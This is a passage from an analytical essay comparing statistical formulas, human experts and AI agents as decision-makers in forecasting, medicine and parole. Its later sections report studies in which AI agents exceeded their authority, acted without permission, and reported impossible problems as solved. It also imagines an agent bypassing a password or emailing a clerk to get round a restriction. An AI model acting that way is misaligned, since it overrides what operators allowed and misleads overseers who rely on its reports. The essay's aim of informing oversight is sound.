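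Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, explained why researchers disagreed about how good experts are. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static fields such as physics. According to Shanteau, experts do well when they get feedback and work on repetitive, fairly predictable problems that they can break into parts. They do badly when they judge behavior or anything else that keeps changing. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition are similar. A truly new situation offers no repetition or feedback, so experts should be weakest in the situations where Peter Klein thinks we need them most.

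Few situations are new in every respect, however. An engineer can judge a bridge of an unprecedented design because the same physics applies. In such cases, someone who can reason from general knowledge has an advantage over a formula with a fixed list of inputs. Language models also have a great deal of general knowledge, so this is a reason to prefer people or AI agents to formulas, but not to prefer people to machines in general.

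### When simple rules beat complex models

Formulas fitted to old data can also fail when conditions change, and a much simpler rule may then do better. In 2008 Google introduced Flu Trends, which estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for flu from what people searched for on Google. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Google's engineers picked 45 variables from 50 million search queries. In the first test, the system's estimates correlated .97 with the official figures. It then failed to predict the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google raised the number of variables to about 160, but the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. Google shut it down in 2015.

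Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Flu Trends with a rule that uses only last week's share of flu visits and predicts that this week's will be the same. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Flu Trends. That comparison slightly favors the rule, because it used official figures that included the government's later corrections. With the figures available at the time, the error was 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Flu Trends. *Psychological AI* adds that the rule was more accurate in every year.

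They say this is partly because Flu Trends had learned from years in which flu peaked in winter, while swine flu spread in the summer. People also search for flu symptoms when they feel fine but have read about an outbreak. A forecast based on last week's figure avoids both problems.

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, accepts the result but thinks the rule did well because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. Suppose flu accounts for about 2% of visits until a new virus raises the level to 5%. A model that keeps forecasting the old average will be about 3 points too low every week until someone updates it, while the rule, which forecasts last week's figure, will be 3 points too low only once. But the rule does worse in calm periods. If weekly figures vary randomly around a steady average with variance $\sigma^2$, forecasting the average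 gives an error variance of $\sigma^2$. Forecasting last week's figure adds that week's random variation, which doubles the error variance to $2\sigma^2$ and makes the typical error about 41% larger.

The last-week rule also fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true number. Castle cites evidence that search data can help predict flu, and argues that a complex model could adapt to sudden shifts as well.

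Castle has the better explanation, but Katsikopoulos and colleagues are right that anyone who builds a complex model should first check whether it predicts better than simply repeating last week's number. In unstable conditions, the evidence favors a method that updates quickly on relevant data. A parole board can't use such a method, because it waits years to learn the outcomes of its decisions. In the flu case, nobody compared the two models with an experienced doctor, so we don't know whether the doctor would have done better than either.

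### AI against the best human forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems had only recently become about as accurate as the best people on ordinary questions about future events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that superforecasters, people whom Tetlock's later research identified as unusually accurate, were still ahead, with an average Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters.

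Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasters' scores on an index where always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialized AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61, all closer to 50 than to 100.

The comparison is not quite fair to either side. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that make them better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. On questions taken from prediction markets,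 forecasters also receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price, so a good score on those questions may be due in large part to the crowd that set the price.

Live tournaments avoid the problem of old forecasts. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. In spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a plausible range from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

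These professionals are among the best forecasters in the world. A bot that matches them probably forecasts better than most of the experts an institution could ask, since those experts are not selected for accuracy. Institutions can therefore no longer safely assume that people have the advantage whenever the future is uncertain.

But a typical tournament question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, which is hardly uncertain in Knight's sense. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) identifies two areas where AI forecasting is weaker. One is conditional questions, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Decision-makers need these most, because they have to compare the results of different actions. AI systems did significantly worse on them about a year earlier, and the researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind the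 top superforecasters.

The other is AI progress, which both the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have underestimated every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. This is probably the best recent example of a development unlike past cases, and it gives no reason to prefer either kind of forecaster. When nobody forecasts well, a decision-maker should rely less on forecasts and choose actions that are tolerable under several outcomes and easy to reverse.

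### When mistakes have unequal costs

So far, the decider that makes fewer mistakes has usually been the better one, but that may not hold when the stakes are high. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a dangerous infection. Missing an infected patient causes 20 units of harm, and treating a healthy one causes 1.

| Decider | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
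| A | 60 | 40 | 90% | 1,240 |
| B | 20 | 130 | 85% | 530 |
| Treat nobody | 100 | 0 | 90% | 2,000 |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |

B makes 50 more mistakes than A but does less than half as much harm. Treating everybody also does less harm than A, even though it is wrong nine times out of ten. B is better whenever a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm.

The table would be the same whether A was a doctor or a formula. With these costs, the hospital should treat anyone whose risk is above $1/21$, or about 4.8%. If A is a statistical model that gives each patient a probability, the hospital can lower the model's cut-off and check whether it then does as well as B. High stakes favor the model in this respect, because a doctor's cut-off is seldom written down and is therefore harder to change.

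Grove and colleagues acknowledged in their 2000 report that comparisons weighted by the harm of errors were lacking. We therefore can't tell from the 136 studies how often the more accurate side was also the less harmful one. A formula tuned to minimize mistakes could look like A, and an expert who worries about missing something could look like B. The reverse is also possible. To find out, we would need to count both kinds of error and agree on how much weight to give each.

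People often respond to high stakes by adding a human reviewer, who may overturn more right decisions than wrong ones. Letting the reviewer change decisions in only one direction may work better. Suppose a nurse can order treatment for patients A has cleared but can't cancel treatment A has ordered. If the nurse catches 30 of the 60 infections A missed but treats another 200 healthy patients, accuracy falls from 90% to 73%, but the total cost falls from 1,240 to 840. Such a reviewer lowers the total cost as long as more than one in 21 of the extra treatments goes to an infected patient.

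The risk of an irreversible mistake justifies delay as well as caution. A doctor can stop an unnecessary antibiotic when the laboratory results arrive, but a surgeon can't put back a healthy organ, so the surgeon should wait longer for evidence if the patient can safely wait. A person, an AI agent or a fixed rule can impose that delay. The advantage of a rule is that it requires the same wait on a busy day, even if someone argues for skipping it, but it also delays patients who need surgery at once unless its makers allowed for emergencies.

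### When one system decides everywhere

The harm a mistake does can also depend on how many others make it at the same time. Suppose 100 hospitals face a new disease, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it. If they judge independently, an average of 5 will be wrong, and the chance that 20 or more are wrong is less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same AI system and it gives the same answer everywhere, the average is still 5, but there is a 95% chance that none is wrong and a 5% chance that all are.

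More generally, if $n$ deciders each have an error rate $p$, and the correlation between any two deciders' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the total number of errors is

$$n\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

For the 100 hospitals, the standard deviation is about 2 when the errors are unrelated, 10 when they correlate at .2, and 22 when they are identical. So even a modest correlation makes large joint failures much more likely.

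Shared errors matter a great deal when the harm grows faster than the number of mistakes, but not much when it simply adds up, as it does with wrongly denied refunds. If 5 out of 100 hospitals miss a disease, the other 95 can take their patients and raise the alarm, but if all 100 miss it, no hospital has a different answer that would reveal the mistake. Flu Trends is a mild real example. Its estimates were too high in nearly every week for two years, so hospitals across the country that relied on it would all have overprepared at the same time.

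Shared errors can also be unfair to individuals. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject only about one qualified applicant in 3,000. If they use the same system, all five will reject one in five, even though no employer has become less accurate.

An institution can limit shared errors by using more than one system, but the second-best system usually makes more mistakes. Suppose half of the hospitals switch to a system with a 7% error rate whose errors are unrelated to the first one's. The average error rate rises from 5% to 6%, while the chance that every hospital is wrong falls from 5% to 0.35%. The switch is worthwhile in an epidemic, where having every hospital wrong is far more than twice as bad as having half of them wrong, but not for refunds.

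Having people decide in some of the hospitals would work the same way, but only if their errors differ from the machine's. They may not differ, because doctors often read the same guidelines, and the forecasts of AI progress show that skilled people and AI systems can all be wrong in the same direction.

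## Is an AI agent more like a formula or an expert?

Formulas owed their success to four properties. A formula is a fully specified procedure that anyone can inspect, and it gives identical answers to identical cases. Its makers have usually checked it against recorded outcomes. Because it doesn't change, its track record is a fair guide to its next prediction as long as the population stays similar. An AI agent has none of these properties automatically, though an institution can set one up to have some of them.

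### A procedure that nobody can read

According to Recht, Meehl used "mechanical rule" to mean any algorithm and treated statistical formulas as one kind. A language model nearly fits this definition. It is a program that calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks among the likely ones at random. If its operator removed the randomness and kept the software and hardware the same, the model would be a mechanical rule in Meehl's sense.

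A parole board can't inspect a language model the way it could inspect Burgess's score. Anyone could read the score's list of 21 factors and object to one of them. The model's procedure consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can look up how much weight it gives to a prisoner's convictions, or whether it gives any to his name. The model can write reasons for a recommendation, but the same procedure generates those reasons, and they may not describe what produced the recommendation.

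A researcher can still test a language model as lens-model studies test human experts, by changing one fact in a file and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The model doesn't tire, so it is easier to study than a parole interviewer, although it is harder to interpret than a points score.

### The same case twice

General-purpose models often give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave eight model families each of its prompts about international crises five times. All five answers were the same for 43% of prompts overall, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) had four Claude models check AI-written code for security flaws ten times, and they gave their most common verdict about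 81% of the time.

Suppose an agent gives its usual recommendation on a parole file 80% of the time and the opposite one otherwise. Two prisoners with identical files will then get different recommendations with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$. A formula would give both prisoners the same recommendation, but people might be less consistent than the agent. In Harris County, two magistrates with similar cases reached the same decision only about 55% of the time, although that figure includes lasting differences between magistrates as well as noise.

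Taking the majority answer across repeated runs removes much of the noise. If runs are independent and each gives the usual answer 80% of the time, a majority of 5 runs gives it 94% of the time and a majority of 11 gives it 99%. Yagubyan (2026) tested this in *The Coin Flip Judge?* with two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which judged 29 pairs of competing answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. A majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. The pairs were deliberately close, so verdicts on ordinary cases should vary less.

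Voting across runs can't remove the influence of irrelevant details that are the same in every run. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. A parole authority would therefore have to fix the exact wording of its instructions, just as it fixes the weights in a formula.

An authority could also use a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five such models twice on the same 50 questions. Four chose the same answer both times for every question, and the fifth did so for 96% of them. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), models chose the same answer in all three runs for 92.3% to 100% of questions, depending on the model. Their probabilities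 still shifted slightly between runs in many cases, which would matter for a prisoner just below a cut-off. Inconsistency therefore results from how people usually run AI models and is avoidable.

But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and a second model may not reveal the mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had decision models and language models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. On criteria with several levels, the models agreed with one another more than with the human grades. When the decision model Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. The human graders may have followed conventions missing from the instructions, which would explain part of the pattern. Even so, an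 institution shouldn't count a second AI system's answer as independent.

### Predicting from a table of facts

A fitted formula gets its weights from past cases of the kind it will judge. A general-purpose language model gets its knowledge from text about almost everything, and on tables of recorded facts this has usually been a poor substitute. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, compared 15 language models with six standard statistical methods in predicting seven outcomes for intensive-care patients. The statistical methods learned from thousands of earlier patients, while the language models received only a description of each patient. These are the best AUCs on one of the two datasets, where 0.5 is guessing:

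| Outcome | Best statistical model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Stay longer than 14 days | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The language models came closest to the statistical models when predicting death, perhaps because medical texts contain a lot about which signs predict it. Who returns within a month may depend more on the particular hospital and its patients, which a model can't learn about from textbooks. Only a Gemini model beat the statistical models, slightly and on one measure for one outcome. The language models included GPT-4o, o1, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all now superseded.

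A newer model did better on some measures. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since replaced, how long patients with five types of cancer would live, and compared its answers with those of statistical models trained separately for each cancer and hospital group. For lung cancer in one group, the typical error was 2.35 years for the language model and 2.16 for the statistical model. For prostate cancer in the same group, the language model's error was smaller (5.52 years against 6.58). But it was worse at ranking patients by risk for every cancer in both groups. With prostate cancer, it put 75% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order, against 82% for the statistical model.

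A forecaster can have a small average error and still rank people badly. Suppose four patients will live 1, 2, 3 and 4 years. Forecasts of 2.6, 2.55, 2.45 and 2.4 years are off by only about 1.1 years on average, but they rank the patients in reverse order. Forecasts of 3, 4, 5 and 6 years are off by 2 years each but rank everyone correctly. A patient who asks how long they have left needs a forecast with a small error, while a parole board choosing whom to release needs a good ranking. The language model was weaker at ranking.

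The little evidence on reoffending is not encouraging either. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a model's forecasts of who would reoffend added no predictive power to the recorded facts, although those facts predicted little themselves. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a study by Mallari and colleagues in which language models generally predicted reoffending worse than the alternatives.

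Training a language model on past cases can close the gap. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) took small models that anyone can download, such as ModernBERT and versions of Llama and Qwen, and trained them further on patients with known outcomes. The best of these reached an AUC of 0.93 in predicting death in intensive care, compared with 0.90 for a model built for the task. They reached 0.89 to 0.90 in predicting whether a transplanted kidney would fail within 360 days, compared with 0.89 for a statistical model that a German transplant center uses.

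In the kidney result, the language models' advantage came from reading the doctors' notes rather than from combining numbers better. When they had only the measurements and other recorded facts, they scored 0.86 to 0.88, slightly below the statistical model.

A language model trained this way is a statistical model as the comparison studies use the term, because its weights come partly from past cases with known outcomes. If it also returns the same output for the same file, those studies apply to it much more directly than to a general-purpose agent. Nobody can interpret its weights, but an institution can check its predictions as it would check a formula's.

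### Language models against doctors

When the task is open-ended, the comparison looks quite different. Traditional formulas could only choose among a few fixed outcomes, so nobody could test them against a doctor who had to think of possible diagnoses. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran that kind of test on 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians each worked from the written record at three points in the patient's stay and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table shows in how many of the 76 cases each list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it:

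| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| First examination by a doctor | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

The model's lead was largest when patients had just arrived and their records contained the least information. This contradicts the common view that people do better when information is scarce, at least when everyone reads the same record. However, the comparison included only two physicians, and the scorers gave the same score only 54% of the time. In a separate test on written cases, an earlier version of o1 did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. An emergency department might care more about catching those than about how often the list contains the right answer.

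Other tests gave similar results. The earlier version of o1 had a median score of 89% on five written cases about how to treat a patient, while physicians in a previous study had scored 34% with their usual references. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared five models with 15 junior doctors on 154 real emergency patients in China. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3, gave the correct main diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the doctors did in 77.5%. Newer models have replaced both o1 and DeepSeek-V3, so current models would probably do better on the same tests.

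*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the conclusions of such studies scientifically invalid because text-only comparisons handicap the physicians. That goes too far, since doctors do give second opinions from written records, and the comparison is fair for that task. But someone had to examine the patient and decide what to write down before either the physicians or the model could begin. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, one of the researchers behind the Boston study, told Narang (2026) that models are good at putting together information a physician has selected. He thinks they are poor at much of the rest of a physician's work, such as hearing hesitation in a patient's voice or phoning other people to investigate. In Meehl's terms, the study tested the model's ability to combine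 facts but not to gather them.

In law, GPT-4o, an older model, behaved more like a formula than the experts did. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. The researchers varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, which the law treats as irrelevant. Law students had done the same, but sympathy had swayed the judges. Whether the model or the judges decided better depends on whether judges should apply the law as written or soften it when it is harsh. The experiment can't settle that, because no later outcome shows which decision was correct.

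### When the facts arrive one at a time

A triage nurse learns about a patient through conversation and has to revise a first impression as new facts come in. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read progressively longer portions of conversations between nurses and patients and rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale. The score measured agreement, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, and penalized larger mistakes more heavily.

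When given the completed record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower when given the conversations, and their scores hardly improved after the first four turns, in which patients said why they had come. Deleting later parts of the conversation barely changed the models' ratings. In another test on 50 conversations, models and clinicians could choose when to commit to a rating. Three clinicians scored 0.89, 0.93 and 0.94, and the best model scored 0.295.

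The models could find the later facts but didn't use them properly in the rating. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT to list warning signs from the rest of the conversation, both found relevant ones. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, the correct rating became less likely as the conversation went on.

The clinicians read the same text as the models, so their advantage didn't come from seeing the patient. Most of the conversations were artificial, however, and developers have since released newer models. Turning on step-by-step reasoning didn't help the larger models. In the Boston study, by contrast, o1 became more accurate as the record grew, possibly because a record puts the important facts in labeled fields, while a conversation scatters them. An agent that gathers facts through many small steps will often find them scattered too, so a good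 score on complete files is weak evidence that it can work a case from the beginning.

### Letting the model rate and the formula combine

An institution can use a language model to rate what is in the file and a formula to combine the ratings. For example, a model could read a parole interview and rate the prisoner from 1 to 5 on evasiveness, remorse and how realistic their work plans are. A formula would then add these ratings to the points for convictions and rule violations. A statistician could fit the weights to past outcomes, and a prisoner who received a 4 for evasiveness could ask which answers were evasive. This arrangement would have helped Einhorn's pathologists, whose separate ratings were more useful than their overall verdicts.

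Averaging five independent ratings of each feature would cut their random error by more than half. To find a bias, such as a tendency to rate people who speak through an interpreter as evasive, someone would have to compare a sample of the ratings with those of careful human readers.

The automated news judge that Goldfarb and colleagues describe already works roughly like this. A language model makes the judgments that require reading, and ordinary computer code adds up the scores and applies deductions. The steps pass their results on as structured data, because a model that summarizes another model's findings may drop or distort some of them. This division lets people check the arithmetic, but they still have to check the judgments too.

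Some evidence suggests that this kind of arrangement can improve predictions of reoffending. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied low-security correctional facilities where residents wrote each other short notes of praise or criticism as part of their therapy. An older language model, BERT, turned the notes into lists of numbers, and a regression used those numbers to predict who would be back in prison within three years. Facts recorded before entry predicted reimprisonment hardly better than chance. With the notes, the AUC rose to between 0.70 and 0.72, similar to published figures for COMPAS.

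That is a large gain, though partly because the recorded facts were such weak predictors. BERT's numbers also don't stand for named features such as remorse, so nobody could tell a resident what had raised their score. The residents wrote the notes for therapy. If they knew the notes affected their release, they would probably write different ones, and the formula could stop working.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), GPT-5 estimated the severity of post-traumatic stress from interviews better than a model trained for the task, but the trained model added information that GPT-5 had missed. Combining the two may therefore work better than using only the more accurate one, as with a doctor and a formula.

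Some institutions may ask a language model to build the formula. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and found that they often predicted the wrong thing. Suppose a child-welfare hotline receives 100 similar calls, each about a different family. Staff investigate 80 of the families, and children in 8 of them later come to harm. They don't investigate the other 20, and children in 8 of those come to harm. A formula fitted to all 100 calls would put the risk of harm at 16%. But someone deciding whether to skip an investigation needs to know the risk without one, which is 40% if the two groups were otherwise alike.

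Zhang and Coston asked AI models to build a predictive model without mentioning this problem. The six older AI models never handled it correctly in child welfare or health care. Five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, did so in 23% of their child-welfare responses and 2% of their health care responses. In another 57% of the child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem but wrote code that didn't solve it. When the researchers specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, the models wrote suitable code 99% to 100% of the time.

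These models can therefore carry out a statistical plan much more reliably than they can choose one. Someone has to decide what the formula should predict before asking a model to build it. Reviewing the model's choice afterward may not be enough. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study in which expert analysts went along with their AI agents' randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices such as which outcome to measure.

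### From answers to actions

None of these accuracy scores measures how an agent will behave when it can act. A model that predicts reoffending well might still release the wrong prisoner because it confused two files, or bypass a password to get a sealed record. A study of its predictions would count neither as an error. Mistakes also become more likely as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 20 steps, and the errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 18% of files.

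Agents sometimes exceed their authority. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) describes another test, AuthorizationBench, with 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents had done so. Agents built on four models did something unauthorized in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, more often under ordinary pressure than when someone had planted malicious instructions. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often. The tasks came from known failures, so these rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work. They do show that, unlike a points score, an agent able to carry out a task may go beyond what its operators meant to allow.

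Models also differ widely in how readily they would act. Pochampally asked ten models whether they would go ahead with proposed actions, such as deleting a file. In scenarios where at least two of three human judges would not have acted, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to act 20% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 40% and GPT-5.6 Sol 55%. The scenarios were short and invented, so these are not the rates to expect in real settings such as a parole office. But the spread is too wide to describe AI agents in general as either careful or reckless.

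An agent's account of its own work also needs separate checking. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models can recognize that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved, so a supervisor who read only the report would approve work that was never done.

### A track record belongs to one version

Burgess's score used the same formula every time, but a company may replace the model inside an agent every few months, often under a similar name. The engineering study found that newer models in its test group were not consistently more accurate than older ones. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one difficulty level in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three. The researchers also repeated two comparisons between older and newer Claude models, and only one of the two differences appeared again. A single test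 can therefore mislead an institution about whether an upgrade helped.

This is a serious problem when outcomes take a long time to appear. If a parole authority needs two years to learn who reoffended, it will finish measuring an agent long after the developer has released a better one. The authority could keep using the old version, as hospitals keep using old risk scores, if the developer still offers it. Or it could test each new version on old files with known outcomes, provided those outcomes weren't in the model's training data. Such a test would measure the new version's predictions, but not what it would do with live access to records.

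A track record is also specific to a task. The Boston results are evidence about diagnosis from a patient's written record, and they support using a similar system for second opinions. They give much less support for letting the same model decide which patients should wait, as the triage study shows, and almost none for letting it decide on parole. Changing an agent's instructions, tools or permissions also partly changes its task, even if the model stays the same.

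### Rules inside the agent

Developers of AI agents have also had to choose between rules and judgment. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should think and act, relies mostly on judgment. It notes that rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are hard for a manipulative user to argue away. But rules also fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. Anthropic therefore reserves fixed constraints for a short list of extreme cases, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to follow these constraints regardless of any argument or instruction.

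OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Some rules apply no matter what anyone asks, but many others are defaults that a developer or user can change.

People who set a fixed constraint accept that it will give the wrong answer in broken-leg cases. That makes sense when false exceptions greatly outnumber real ones. If 1,000 people offer a persuasive reason for needing help with a biological weapon and only one is telling the truth, a model that makes exceptions for persuasive reasons will do far more harm than one that refuses everybody. The balance is different for a rule such as "never discuss medication doses", because many people have ordinary reasons to ask.

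Neither document is evidence that a model behaves as its developer intends. Pochampally used DelegationBench to test one part of this, whether agents know when to ask before acting. The benchmark has 156 scenarios, many in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, an agent is tidying a downloads folder. One scenario involves moving an image to the trash, where the user can get it back for 30 days, and the other involves deleting it permanently. Pochampally asked ten models whether they would act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

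Pochampally tested three of the ten models on cases where a written policy settled whether to act or ask, and they behaved much like the clerk in Meehl's studies. They made the right choice 97.3% to 100% of the time, and their only mistakes were six unnecessary questions.

Without a rule, the models' caution depended on how the test was set up. All ten asked the user less often when they had to carry out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action in the same scenario. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Pochampally can't say why, because the tests differed in several ways. The judging test gave the models a specific action and a menu that included asking for permission, while the tool test required them to come up with the action themselves and didn't mention permission, although they could still ask. Real work is usually more like the tool test, so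 an institution that relies on what an agent says it would do may overestimate how careful the agent will be.

High agreement with people's answers was also a poor guide to judgment. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words. It agreed with the majority of the three human judges in 69% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs of scenarios (19%) that differed in one important feature, while the models' answers changed in 46% to 71% of them. The three judges were computer science students who often disagreed, so the agreement scores are rough. The comparison still shows why an institution should test an agent on pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, since an agent, like a formula, can do well on average while ignoring that fact.

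Written rules help most when someone can state in advance what needs permission. "Ask before permanently deleting a file" is easy to write and follow, whereas "Ask when the user would want you to" relies on the agent's judgment, which is where Pochampally found the gaps. Even a clear instruction is only text that the model takes into account. A restriction in the surrounding software is stronger, because it can prevent an agent from issuing a release order however the agent interprets its instructions. But it has to cover every route to the same result, because an agent that can't issue the order itself might still email a clerk who can.

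## Reasons for a human decider other than accuracy

Suppose an AI agent does better than any parole board on every measure. It predicts reoffending more accurately, finds more missing records and never exceeds its permissions. Some legal scholars would then see no reason to keep the board. In their view, which Cox (2026) calls the Better Decision Argument in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, people have a right only to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

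In this case, a human decider would usually cause more wrong decisions. If a board member overruled the agent in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the agent had been right in 35 of them, there would be 20 more wrong decisions overall. Several arguments for human involvement don't depend on accuracy, but most of them don't require a person to decide every case.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

One argument is that a person must make decisions such as whether to release a prisoner, because otherwise nobody would answer for them. When a released prisoner kills someone, the victim's family can ask who let him out and demand that this person resign or pay. An AI agent has no job or money to lose.

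But whoever answers for a decision need not have made it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. A parole authority could answer for its agent in the same way. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) notes that strict liability can settle legal responsibility. It makes a system's owner responsible for its failures even if the owner took every care. Having a human decider doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay. In the United States, for example, people generally can't sue a judge for damages over a ruling.

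Compensation may not satisfy a family that wants someone to blame. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for an agent's mistake, but the same is true when careful people decide. If a board releases 100 prisoners who each have a 15% risk of failure, about 15 will fail even if the board did nothing wrong. People deserve blame when they ignored a warning or never tested the system, and those who bought or ran an agent can do either.

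It would be unfair to blame a supervisor who had to approve 200 recommendations a day. Li and colleagues point out that whoever signs off needs the evidence, the time and the power to act. So this argument is a reason to have a named person or institution that is liable for mistakes and can shut the agent down, but not to have a person decide every case.

### Contesting the decision

A prisoner who is refused parole may know that the rule violation in his file was committed by another man with the same name. He can correct the mistake only if he learns what the decision was based on. In Davidovic's parole example, prisoners may need to understand a risk tool well enough to challenge its assessment of them, even if the tool is precise and has equally low rates of false alarms across racial groups.

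The stated reasons serve this purpose only if they are the real ones. Many people object to AI deciders because nobody can check whether an AI system's explanation matches how it reached its answer. Cox replies that conscientious judges often give reasons that aren't their real ones. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that the law requires her to hold a prisoner and 40% likely that it forbids this. She may reasonably release him if wrongful imprisonment would be much worse than wrongful release. Her written opinion will then argue that the law forbids holding him, which she thinks is probably false.

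An explicit formula is easier to inspect than either a judge or an AI agent. Manchanda and colleagues studied 21 bail magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Leaving aside the decisions that no simple rule explained, small decision trees could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the magistrates. But the trees differed from one magistrate to another, and two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. A 22-year-old defendant couldn't have discovered this from his own hearing. If the court had used a published points score, his lawyer could have seen how many points he got for his age and argued that the number was wrong.

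This is a good defense of formulas, but it doesn't apply to a language model whose written reasons may not match how it reached its decision. A published formula also can't take account of an argument its makers didn't foresee. Manchanda and colleagues themselves want people to remain available for cases with wrong data or unusual circumstances.

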